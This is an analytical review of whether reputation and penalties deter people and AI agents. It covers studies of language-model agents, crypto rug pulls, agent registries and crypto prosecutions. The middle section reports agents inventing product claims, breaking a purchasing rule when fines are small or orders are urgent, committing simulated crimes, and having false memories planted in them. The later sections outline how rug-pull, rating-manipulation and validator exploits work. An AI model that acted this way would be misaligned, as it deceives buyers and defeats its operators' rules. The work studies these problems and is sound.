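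The second comparison is weaker. Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people into the Facebook period, all of whom had already used their Facebook picture on the site. The move to Facebook also meant that comments could appear in front of the writer's friends and relatives, and people may argue less in front of them. Neither comparison had a control group, and the researchers did not know whether the site had changed its moderation at the same time.

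The Korean and American studies measured different things, so their results may be compatible. Cho and Kwon found that visible social profiles went with less swearing in Korean comments, while Moore and colleagues found that they went with less reasoning in Huffington Post comments. People whose friends are reading may be both more polite and less willing to argue.

### Anonymity or disposability

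Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argued in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (2008) that the trouble comes from disposable identities, not from anonymity. They describe a masked ball that admits no latecomers. If a guest called Bob breaks the rules, the organisers can tear off his mask or throw him out. Throwing him out punishes him without revealing who he is, but it works only because the rule against latecomers stops him from changing his costume and walking back in.

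The laboratory results support this argument well. In Wibral's game, buyers never learned sellers' names, and the two markets with ratings differed only in whether sellers could erase their profiles. In Kamei's game, a permanent number visible to the whole group raised cooperation from 33% to 76%, although it didn't reveal who the player was.

The Huffington Post case also fits the argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disposability. Authenticating through Facebook made a user's identity both harder to replace and easier to trace. Fredheim and Moore's *Anonymity and Online Discussion* distinguishes these properties as durability and traceability, and associates durability with better conduct and traceability with people leaving. The first change at the Huffington Post increased both, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

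The South Korean case is harder to reconcile with the argument. Citizens cannot easily replace a national identification number, so verified accounts should have been harder to discard, yet the regulator found almost no improvement. A lasting identity probably restrains people only if somebody acts on the record attached to it. In Wibral's market, a bad rating cost the seller money in the next round. An abusive Korean commenter lost nothing unless a site banned the account or a victim went to the police, and an account on a news site may not have been worth much.

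Exclusion may be enough to deter spam, insults and small frauds, but it may not deter someone who stands to gain a lot. If Bob steals a necklace at the ball, he may value it more than all the parties he will miss.

### From people to software

Many participants behaved better than their incentives required. In the last round of Wibral's game, when reputation no longer had value, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a return of at least 50%. Other sellers could have erased their profiles far more often than they did. If an operator had programmed a seller to keep everything and erase its profile every round, and buyers had sent it the 4.88 points they sent to new sellers, it would have earned about 24.6 points per round, compared with 20.74 for the badly rated sellers. Buyers would have become warier if many sellers had done this. Still, the calculation shows how much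 of the market's remaining honesty came from the sellers' own restraint, which an operator who wants to cheat can leave out of an agent.

Inconvenience will also deter software less than it deters people. The Huffington Post's first change worked partly because opening another Facebook account is a nuisance, but a program can open thousands unless Facebook detects it. Ford and Strauss made the same point about the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Attackers can pay people to solve them, and puzzles that consume computing time merely slow down someone who controls many machines. A monetary charge like Kamei's is better suited to software, because a program that maximises profit has to count it as a cost, but the charge has to rise with the amount the agent can steal.

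The experiments also protected the ratings in ways that an open registry does not. Each of Wibral's sellers had one profile at a time, only buyers who had sent points could rate, and those buyers had to rate every time. Where operators can fake reviews, the benefit Wibral found from ratings with erasable profiles may shrink or disappear.

Software on the buying side might partly make up for this. Wibral's buyers lost money on new sellers on average but kept sending them almost half of what they had. A purchasing agent could send nothing to any seller without a history, which would remove the profit from starting again under a new name. That rule would also shut out the real newcomers, who gave Wibral's buyers a 40% return.

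## Do language-model agents respond to records and penalties?

A purchasing agent that refuses to deal with unknown sellers is following a rule its operator chose. But operators often set only a goal, such as earning as much as possible, and the agent works out how to reach it. Deterrence could therefore target either the person who decides to deploy an agent or the agent that decides what to do. Economic models tend not to distinguish between the two. Gatta and colleagues, for instance, attribute the decision to cheat to "the agent or the entity controlling it".

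A penalty can deter an operator who uses an agent to defraud buyers only if the operator has something to lose. If an honest operator's agent starts cheating on its own, a penalty helps only if it changes the agent's choices or makes the operator supervise it better.

### Why a bad rating may not discipline an agent

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot discipline language-model agents. In their account, others observe an actor's behaviour, rate it and offer the actor more or less work as a result, and the prospect of losing work improves later behaviour. This feedback loop has eight preconditions. The actor must keep one identity, behave consistently enough for its past to predict its future, and deal with others repeatedly. Others must be able to observe it, and both sides must remember what happened. Bad ratings must hurt the actor, new identities must be hard to obtain, and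 onlookers must learn from seeing others punished.

People mostly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which lasts, suffers and cannot be copied. Hu and colleagues identify four features of agents that undermine these conditions.

| Feature of agents | What it means in practice | Preconditions it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable parts | An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory separately | One lasting identity, consistent behaviour |
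| Changeable persona | A new prompt, or just a long conversation, can alter how the model behaves | Consistent behaviour, repeated dealings with the same party |
| Detachable memory | The model does not change as it works, and the operator can erase its stored notes | Memory, sensitivity to sanctions, learning from others' punishment |
| Free copying | An operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one | One lasting identity, costly new identities |

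Hu and colleagues illustrate the memory problem with a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context, the text it is currently working from, that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context is cleared. Stored memories are a poor substitute because operators can edit them and attackers can plant false ones. They cite one attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries.

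This is a strong argument against expecting punishment to reform an agent. It is weaker against deterrence, which only requires the agent to consider a future penalty when it chooses. A prompt that describes the penalty can supply that information in every session. Hu and colleagues also write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when names are free, but in Friedman and Resnick's model, dues from newcomers preserve most of the cooperation.

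### The container and the configuration

Ratings attach to an agent's name or wallet, which Hu and colleagues call the container, but the agent's behaviour depends on the configuration inside it. Some proposals model agent identifiers on aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues object that an airframe stays physically the same and must be recertified after modifications, while an operator can change an agent's configuration without anyone noticing.

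An operator can exploit this gap by changing the configuration behind a good name or moving that configuration to a new name. An operator can also copy someone else's agent by querying a trusted agent many times to imitate it, then running a modified copy that benefits from the resemblance.

Two experiments show how much an agent's behavior can vary with its model or written profile, either of which can change while its name stays the same. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran a company purchasing assistant called Penny on twelve different models. Under identical instructions, the share of purchases that complied with an environmental rule ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and standard benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, gave ten agents in a simulated town the same model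 but different written profiles. One agent, Anchor, committed about nine-tenths of the crimes in one of their studies.

Okamoto and colleagues also found that a model's pattern of compliance in their first tests predicted how it behaved in later ones. A fixed configuration may therefore be predictable enough to rate, if the rating lapses when the operator changes the configuration.

Tests of whether agents have a stable identity are less encouraging. Hu and colleagues cite Perrier and Bennett (2025), whose tests gave agents a score of zero for identifiability. They also cite Douglas and colleagues (2026), who found that changing whether a model treated itself as a single conversation, a set of weights or a persona affected its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. An agent that treats itself as one conversation may have little reason to protect a name that later conversations will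 use, though this matters less if the penalty would disrupt its current task.

### Incentives without feelings

Arbel and colleagues argue that agents can respond to penalties without being able to suffer. They note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins. An agent that pursues a goal already adapts to obstacles, for example by moving its work elsewhere when a computer is slow. A legal penalty is another obstacle, and a competent agent will refrain from misconduct if the penalty would set back its goal by more than the misconduct would advance it. For this to work, the penalty has to affect something the agent is pursuing, and the agent has to learn about it while working.

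They think penalizing people is not enough, for the same reason that the law punishes a violent shop worker as well as, or instead of, the employer. The employer often cannot foresee the crime, but the worker can choose not to commit it. Likewise, an operator who checked every decision an agent made would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame for Betty's crimes. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will gladly confess, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an agent that share a goal resemble this second pair, since deleting one does little harm to the goal if the others continue. A penalty would have to take something they all need, such as money or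 computing power. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that people would own and AI systems would run, partly to make such penalties possible.

### Reputation among agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for reputation. The study used groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. After each encounter, the agents wrote assessments of themselves and their partners, decided whether to deal with those partners again, and could gossip about them. By the end, 93% of choices in a prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, compared with 9% without this system. Participation in a voluntary energy-saving scheme was 85% instead of 19%, and 98% of investments succeeded instead of 17%. Removing only the gossip made little difference. Removing only the reputations cut the three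 figures to 46%, 29% and 26%.

Hu and colleagues reply that this system worked because the agents kept their identities and configurations and because nobody tried to manipulate it. Prompting agents to assess their own reputation may also have hinted that they should cooperate.

Newer models responded less to reputation when they were told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. On its scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

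| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game, no history | 7% |
| New partners each round, who see a player's last three rounds | 32% |
| The same, plus the histories of the player's earlier partners | 23% |
| The same partners every round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

Adding more history did not help, although the gap between 32% and 23% is within the margin of error. The models nearly always defected against partners who had just defected, so they used the record to punish. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Players lacked a history only at the start, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time. If the same pattern held in an open market, a new name would be worth more than a good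 record, the opposite of what Friedman and Resnick's dues require.

The result for fixed partners improves on earlier findings. According to Ren and colleagues, Akata and colleagues (2025) found that older models often defected permanently after a single betrayal. Hu and colleagues interpret the same work as showing that prompts rather than experience shaped how the models played.

### Fines, lost sales and sanctions

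A seller's agent may ignore a penalty unless something draws its attention to the penalty. In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, merchant agents competed for buyers by writing product listings. Even when told to be honest, they invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. When complaints lowered their ratings and sales, merchants invented much less than others whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote. This restraint depended on a note that the software added whenever a rating fell, prompting the merchant to reconsider what it had done. Simply stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. An operator who prefers the extra sales from false listings could leave the note out.

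Deposits also reduced deception in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market using the older GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers misdescribed their goods when only ratings constrained them, but did so less when they could back a description with money that a buyer could claim by showing the description was false.

Okamoto and colleagues tested fines that would fall on the agent's employer. The agent had to order toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate that the rule required, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely, and returned to 100% with a likely fine of $7,200.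 The small fine was not worth avoiding, because it was equal to the saving and would probably never be imposed. Mentioning it seems to have led the model to treat the rule as a cost to weigh rather than a prohibition. Most models were steadier, and nine of the twelve still complied at least 84% of the time. Each percentage is based on at most 25 trials.

News of another company's fine had the opposite effect. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, the news raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some agents can therefore learn from others' punishment, which Hu and colleagues doubt, as long as someone tells them about it. But under the same rule and fine, telling the agent that the purchase was urgent cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

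Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the most direct test of a record, in a simulated town where agents, all running Grok 4.20, could work, vote, steal, intimidate, punch and burn buildings. Cryptographically signing every action, with no enforcement, made no clear difference to crime. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with signatures and 12.3 without, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. Disposable names cannot explain this result because every agent's identity was fixed, but nobody was using the record to impose consequences.

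The researchers then let agents report crimes from anywhere and sanctioned the offender whenever a report was proven. 42% of reports succeeded when proof depended on witnesses, and 92% succeeded when it came from the signed record. Total crimes were 154 with witnesses and 118 with the record, and crimes by agents other than Anchor fell from 28 to 11. The prompt told agents in the signed-record group that a reported crime was always proven, so this statement may have deterred them as much as the proof did.

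Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanctions were also too weak to deter a calculating offender. Intimidating someone gained 80 points of influence and a proven report lost the offender 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected loss would be about 70 points, less than the gain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

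Agents may also be poor at punishing each other. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. The same option lowered language-model agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), partly because agents punished generous contributors too. Costly sanctions performed worst of the arrangements in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), because agents left the punishing to others. In a 2025 experiment that *PAVE* (2026) describes, reasoning models joined a group without sanctions and exploited it, while the older GPT-4o joined the group that punished free-riders. A market that relies on agents to enforce its rules may therefore get little enforcement.

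### Deterring the operator, the agent or both

If Hu and colleagues are right that only people can be deterred, reputation can still work, because the operator loses business when buyers avoid its agent. The rating would have to be tied to the agent's configuration, or the operator could cheat buyers by changing what runs behind a trusted name. Where the gain from cheating exceeds the value of the name, deterrence would need a deposit or a principal whom a court can reach. Penalties could also push operators to choose models that comply and to restrict what their agents can do. Hu and colleagues warn that as agents delegate to other agents, the person who takes the blame may have had little control over the outcome.

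If agents also respond to penalties, penalties can prevent some harms that an honest operator would not have noticed in time. An agent doesn't need to own anything to respond, since Okamoto's purchasing agents responded to fines on their employer. Identifying the principal therefore has a second use, because a fine that a company will actually have to pay can influence its software as well as its managers. The fine must be likely and larger than the gain, because for some models a weak fine is worse than no fine.

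Operators who intend to cheat can instruct their agents to ignore penalties, and can also withhold news of penalties or erase the agents' memory. A profit-seeking agent that does weigh penalties can also consider changing its name, as a human seller can. The agents studied by Ren, Tewolde and Hyland-Wood could not change their names, so a bad record was harder for them to escape than it would be on an open registry.

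## What public ledgers show about conduct under disposable identities

Unlike the agents in these experiments, users of a public blockchain can change names at will, but the record of what they did remains. Programs already do much of the trading on blockchains, and Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that AI agents now control their own wallets and move money without a person approving each transaction. Blockchains are therefore the nearest thing to a field test of whether visible records restrain people who can change names. Most of the measurements concern people who issue crypto tokens, often using scripts, rather than language-model agents. But a token issuer, like an agent's operator, can choose whether to keep or drop a name.

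This test has no control group because researchers have studied only public ledgers. They can count the frauds that occurred but not the ones that publicity prevented. To measure prevention, they would need a similar market where addresses are also free but histories are hidden.

### How a rug pull works

Anyone can create a token on an existing blockchain, but the issuer then needs somewhere to trade it. On exchanges such as Uniswap (on Ethereum) and PancakeSwap (on BNB Smart Chain), the issuer sets up a liquidity pool, which holds some of the new token and some of an established currency. A program sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, so each purchase adds currency to the pool, removes tokens and raises the price. Whoever funded the pool can normally withdraw their share at any time. In a rug pull, the issuer waits for buyers to add currency and then withdraws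 everything, leaving the buyers with tokens that nobody wants.

*Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022) traces one such fraud. In June 2021 an issuer created a token called OnlyFans, after the subscription site, and 12 seconds later put it into a pool with 20 BNB, worth about $7,180. The first buyer arrived within six seconds of that. Buyers added 2.67 BNB in all, and after two hours the issuer withdrew everything and made about $958.

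By March 2022 the same address had created 17,936 tokens, which shared 76 names and lasted a median of 45 minutes. The issuer kept finding buyers without changing address, although buyers of the later tokens could have looked it up and seen that it had already created thousands of dead tokens.

### How common the frauds are

Counts of rug pulls depend on how researchers identify them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trade or Trick?*, began with tokens that copied the names of established ones, added other tokens by the same creators, and used a classifier and manual checks to find more. Cernera and colleagues used a simpler rule, which Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues (2024) later adopted in *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones*. Under this rule, a pool counts as a rug pull if it had a single deposit and a single withdrawal of at least 99% of that deposit's share, all within a day.

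In *From Hype to Collapse*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Solana, a blockchain where issuing a token costs less than $20. They looked for issuers who withdrew the pool or froze buyers' accounts, and for "pump-and-dump" tokens, whose insiders sell at a high price and leave other holders with the loss.

| Study | Market and period | Rug pulls found | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
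| Xia and colleagues | Uniswap, May to December 2020 | 10,920 tokens | 50% of tokens |
| Cernera and colleagues | Ethereum, to March 2022 | 21,594 pools | 31% of pools |
| Cernera and colleagues | BNB Smart Chain, to March 2022 | 266,340 pools | 27% of pools |
| Huynh and colleagues | Uniswap, to July 2024 | 161,329 pools | 45% of pools |
| Huynh and colleagues | PancakeSwap, to July 2024 | 470,712 pools | 28% of pools |
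| Chen and colleagues | Three Solana exchanges, January to June 2025 | 76,469 tokens | 76% of new tokens |

Because the definitions and markets differ, the table doesn't show that fraud rose from 50% to 76%. Intent is also least certain for the Solana figure. Pump-and-dump tokens make up 79% of it, and the rule for spotting them, which relies on a steep fall in the number of holders, might also catch an honest token that people lost interest in. When Chen and colleagues audited 382 of their labels, they found only one mistake, but the audit mainly checked whether each token's history fitted the pattern. They also found nine slower frauds in a sample of 100 tokens that they had not labelled as rug pulls.

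The frauds are quick. Of the pools that Xia and colleagues identified, issuers emptied 86% within a day, including 37% within an hour. On Solana, the median time from a token's creation to the first fraudulent profit was about 35 minutes. Losses totaled at least $16 million in the 2020 study and at least $151 million in the Solana study.

A typical fraud earns little, though. On BNB Smart Chain, an attempt cost about $10 and made a profit only 39% of the time. If the issuer didn't fake any trades, a successful attempt earned about 0.11 BNB on average and a failed one lost about 0.03 BNB at most. The expected gain was therefore roughly 0.025 BNB, or $9, per attempt, which is worthwhile only for someone who can repeat the fraud many times.

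A rug pull attempt cost more on Ethereum, about $400. Cernera and colleagues found a twelfth as many rug pulls there but also a fourteenth as many pools, so frauds made up a similar share of the pools on both chains. The chains differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a flat charge may deter honest issuers as much as dishonest ones.

The newest figures come from Pump.fun, a site where people can launch a Solana token in seconds. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) counts about 4.32 million wallets that created tokens there, averaging 2.57 each. Only 1.2% launched 15 or more. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) reports that some of the busiest creators issued more than 2,000 tokens in one month. Pump.fun prevents the classic rug pull, in which creators withdraw the liquidity pool, so they can profit only by trading, which still allows pump-and-dump schemes.

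### Grouping addresses

An address used for one fraud could belong to a first-time offender or to someone with hundreds of addresses. About 76% of the scam-token creators in the 2020 Uniswap data issued only one scam token, and 87.6% of the Pump.fun creators launched only one token of any kind. Cernera and colleagues treated every address as a different person, though they acknowledged that one person could use several. On that assumption, they found that 20% to 24% of all tokens came from 1% of the addresses that created tokens.

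Researchers can estimate the number of issuers more accurately by tracing payments between addresses. Xia and colleagues flagged an address as an accomplice if it traded in a scam pool with money it had received from the issuer, or sent its takings back to the issuer. They found 41,118 such addresses. Huynh and colleagues linked two scam addresses if one had paid the other directly or both had worked on the same pool, and treated each connected set as a single party.

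Many of these sets had a recognisable shape. In a "star", one central address funds many others or collects their profits. In a "chain", each address carries out its frauds and then sends the money to a fresh address, which does the same. The longest chain contained 713 addresses.

Huynh and colleagues checked the groups by comparing the published code of the scam tokens. Tokens from the same group were on average more than 70% similar, while those from different groups were less than 30% similar. This is good evidence that the groups are mostly real, although scammers can copy each other's code.

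On PancakeSwap, about half of the 238,280 scam addresses fell into 18,042 groups, the largest of which had 23,399 members. If each group is one party, the number of separate issuers falls by 43% on PancakeSwap and 25% on Uniswap. The true number may be lower, because the method left out exchanges and mixers, which pool many customers' money. A scammer who sends money through one of these services appears as two unrelated parties.

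Analysts can also wrongly link addresses, since a payment between two addresses doesn't prove that one person controls both. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) tests how much its results depend on how it groups wallets into teams. It also treats a price collapse with concentrated selling as a pattern of behaviour, not as proof of manipulation.

Grouping addresses could make a bad record follow an issuer to a new address, which reputation needs when names are disposable. In practice, this often doesn't happen. Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, labelled one address as a scam. That address had sent 74 ether to a second one, which carried out another rug pull but had no label when Huynh and colleagues checked. The transfer was public, but Etherscan appears to have labelled addresses case by case.

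Grouping addresses still doesn't give a victim a name or any assets to claim. Finding the person behind them usually requires information from outside the ledger. One scammer in the same study had received starting funds from OKX, a centralised exchange. Such exchanges hold their customers' assets and mostly verify their identities, so they may be able to name a suspect or block a withdrawal.

### Why buyers kept losing money

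Many buyers didn't use the information they had. Xia and colleagues found 433 addresses that emptied a pool, refilled it and defrauded a new set of buyers with the same token. One issuer made about $43,000 in half an hour, refilled the pool four minutes later and took another $16,000 the same day. Another issuer made about $46,000 from 58 tokens whose published code let anyone buy but only the issuer sell.

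Some of these buyers were sniper bots, programs that buy new tokens within seconds of a pool's opening to resell them at a higher price. Cernera and colleagues identified 130 addresses on BNB Smart Chain that behaved this way. These addresses traded in about 87% of the rug-pull pools and made 24% of all trades in them. Almost a third of the bots' trades went through in the same block, or batch of transactions, as the issuer's first deposit.

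At that point the pool had no history to check, but the issuer's address often had one. The bots' operators could have programmed them to avoid known scammers, as Cernera and colleagues recommend. Software can therefore make a public record more or less useful, depending on whether it checks the record before every trade or trades too fast to consult it.

The public record can also mislead, because one party trading through several addresses can look like many separate buyers. The creator of a token called PUMPKIN put about 2 ether into its pool and took out 9.27, an apparent profit of more than $11,000 in under an hour. Huynh and colleagues grouped the addresses and found that all the big buyers belonged to the creator's own group, and that the real profit was only 0.12 ether.

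Public data, however, make it possible to detect many of these frauds. Xia and colleagues built a classifier that found about 97% of the scam tokens in its test data, with few false alarms. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) presents a tool that analyzes the code of tokens and can spot those designed to trap buyers. Uniswap and PancakeSwap also warn users who choose an unofficial pair of tokens.

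But detection often comes too late. The Uniswap classifier relied partly on withdrawals from the pool, which happen after buyers have lost their money. Code analysis needs published code, which most contracts lack, and it doesn't help much on Solana, where nearly all the frauds depend on the issuer's actions rather than malicious code. None of these studies measured how many buyers heeded a warning. About 8% of the rug-pull attempts on BNB Smart Chain attracted no buyers at all, but this could reflect caution or lack of interest.

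Some projects last long enough to have a reputation worth protecting. Chen and colleagues compared 117 confirmed rug pulls with 65 tokens that a Solana trading service had verified. The median life was about a year for the verified tokens and 17 minutes for the rug pulls. This fits Gatta and colleagues' argument that an owner with future income to lose has a reason to stay honest. The comparison doesn't show that reputation kept the issuers honest, because the researchers chose tokens already in good standing, and some of the teams behind them may be publicly known.

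### ERC-8004 and the first registries for AI agents

The ERC-8004 registries, one where agents can list an identity and one that collects reviews of them, launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Each identity can link to a file that describes the agent's services. The standard also includes a third registry for independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May 2026. Xiong and colleagues measured the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum.

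| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Besides the placeholders, the registries contain many near-copies. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77% shared one of just 50 texts. Registered devices also far outnumber active ones on io.net, a network for renting out computing power. According to Wu, it lists 327,000, partly because of a wave of fake sign-ups in 2024, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

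The number of agents per wallet is a poor guide to the number per owner. Some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Conversely, the even spread on BNB Smart Chain might hide operators who use many wallets. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) finds that registrations per registering address differ more than tenfold between blockchains. It describes some operators who register many agents from one wallet and others who use many wallets for one agent, and notes that a limit per address does not restrict the second group.

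Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer's address and grouping reviewers with a common source. Unrelated people can share a source, such as a service that funds new wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags across many agents, which suggests automation. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in the main stablecoin require.

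Fake reviews can destroy a good record as well as create one. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and it accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, one more review can move the average to any target *t* if its score is

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and submitting one typically costs a few cents or less. A competitor could therefore wipe out a good record that an operator had spent months earning in one transaction, which weakens the incentive to earn one. The standard's designers advise users to select trustworthy reviewers before averaging scores, but the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

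Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the range of scores, and requiring each review to cite a real payment or task. They also propose making their method of detecting Sybil attacks a permanent defence, by grouping reviewers by the source of their money and capping each group's influence. Operators could try to evade the cap by funding each reviewer from an account at a large exchange. The link between the reviewers would then be in the exchange's private records, not on the public ledger.

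## Crypto enforcement cases and where the names came from

Before a visible transaction leads to a penalty or a refund, investigators have to find a person, a court needs jurisdiction over that person, prosecutors have to prove an offence, and someone has to get hold of the money. Six well-known crypto cases stalled at different steps, although the transactions in all six were public.

### Bitfinex and the six-year trail

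In August 2016 a hacker broke into Bitfinex, a crypto exchange, and sent 119,754 bitcoins, then worth about $71 million, to an outside wallet. According to the IRS's *Bitfinex hacker and wife plead guilty to money laundering conspiracy*, the hacker then went back into the exchange's network and deleted log files. The transfers stayed on the Bitcoin blockchain, where nobody could delete them. Most of the coins remained in the outside wallet for more than five years.

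Janczewski's *Statement of Facts*, an affidavit by an investigator at the US tax agency, describes how the government followed the rest. From January 2017, software split some of the coins into thousands of small transfers. Part of the money passed through AlphaBay, a market for illegal goods that held its customers' deposits. The blockchain doesn't show whose deposits a withdrawal from such a market came from. But a chart in the affidavit matches coins to particular AlphaBay accounts, which suggests that investigators had the market's records.

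The names came from exchanges that had checked their customers' identities. Ilya Lichtenstein had opened an account in his own name in January 2015, before the theft, and proved his identity with a driving licence and a selfie. Coins traceable to the theft reached that account in February 2017. He used the account to buy gold and had it delivered to his home. Investigators traced the money to more than a dozen accounts in the names of Lichtenstein, his wife Heather Morgan, or their businesses.

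The couple also used false names. Eight accounts at one exchange were in strangers' names, but groups of them shared an email provider, internet addresses or dates of creation. The exchange asked for more identification for seven of the accounts, and when nobody answered, it froze those seven with about $186,000 inside. These checks cost the owner money but did not reveal who the owner was.

Investigators found another link to the couple in a $500 Walmart gift card, which someone bought in May 2020 with coins from the couple's network of addresses. The buyer gave a Russian email address but connected through a server rented in Lichtenstein's name. Part of the card was then spent through Morgan's Walmart account on goods for delivery to the couple's home.

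The government still could not take the coins, because only someone with the private keys could move them. Agents obtained Lichtenstein's cloud storage under a search warrant in 2021 but could not read much of it. On 31 January 2022 they decrypted a file listing about 2,000 addresses and their keys, and used the keys to take 94,636 bitcoins, about 79% of those stolen and then worth $3.6 billion. The storage also held login details for the accounts opened under false names, with the word "FROZEN" beside six of them.

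Lichtenstein and Morgan pleaded guilty, and the government seized about $475 million more after their arrests. The IRS's *Bitfinex hacker sentenced in money laundering conspiracy involving billions in stolen cryptocurrency* (2024) reports that a court sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison in November 2024. He was convicted of conspiring to launder the money, not of the hack. The Justice Department took the position that this offence had no "victims" under crime victims' rights law, although it invited people harmed by the hack to come forward. Even in this case, the most successful of the six, recovering the coins did not settle who should have them. Anyone with a claim to the forfeited property had to go through a separate court process, which the Justice Department (2024) described when it announced the sentence.

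### Known traders and disputed offences

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by software on a blockchain. The platform valued his position at the inflated price and let him borrow crypto worth about $110 million against it. The transactions were public, and he soon announced that he was behind them, so no one had to search for a name. *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025), published by TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain tracing, recounts his statement and the return of $67 million to the group that governed the platform. He returned the money under a deal with the group, before anyone had charged him.

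A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. The judge vacated the two convictions because he found too little connection between New York, where prosecutors had brought the case, and the trades, which Eisenberg had made from Puerto Rico. Prosecutors could then consider retrying him on those two charges.

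The acquittal was a more serious setback. Wire fraud requires deception, and the judge found no false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service, that nothing in its software obliged a borrower to repay, and that the platform itself had valued the collateral. Prosecutors replied in December 2025 that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, that Mango's user guide said borrowers must pay interest, and that people could pause the software, as they did after the loss. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

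The ruling does not mean that everything software permits is lawful. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's code allowed. Eisenberg was sentenced to four years in prison for a separate crime, possessing child sexual abuse material, which officers found when they arrested him.

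The brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from automated traders, in a scheme closer to what AI agents might do to each other. Computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum. Trading bots scan the transactions waiting to go into a block, and may buy a token just before someone else's large purchase, then sell it just after at a higher price.

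DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers exploited this. They set up more than a dozen validators and waited for one of them to get a turn. They proposed a purchase as bait, and the bots prepared to buy $25 million of thinly traded tokens ahead of it. The validator should not have seen the block's contents until it had committed to them with a signature, but the brothers submitted an invalid signature that caused an intermediary program called a relay to reveal them anyway. The brothers then replaced their purchase with a sale, took the bots' money and left them with tokens that were hard to sell.

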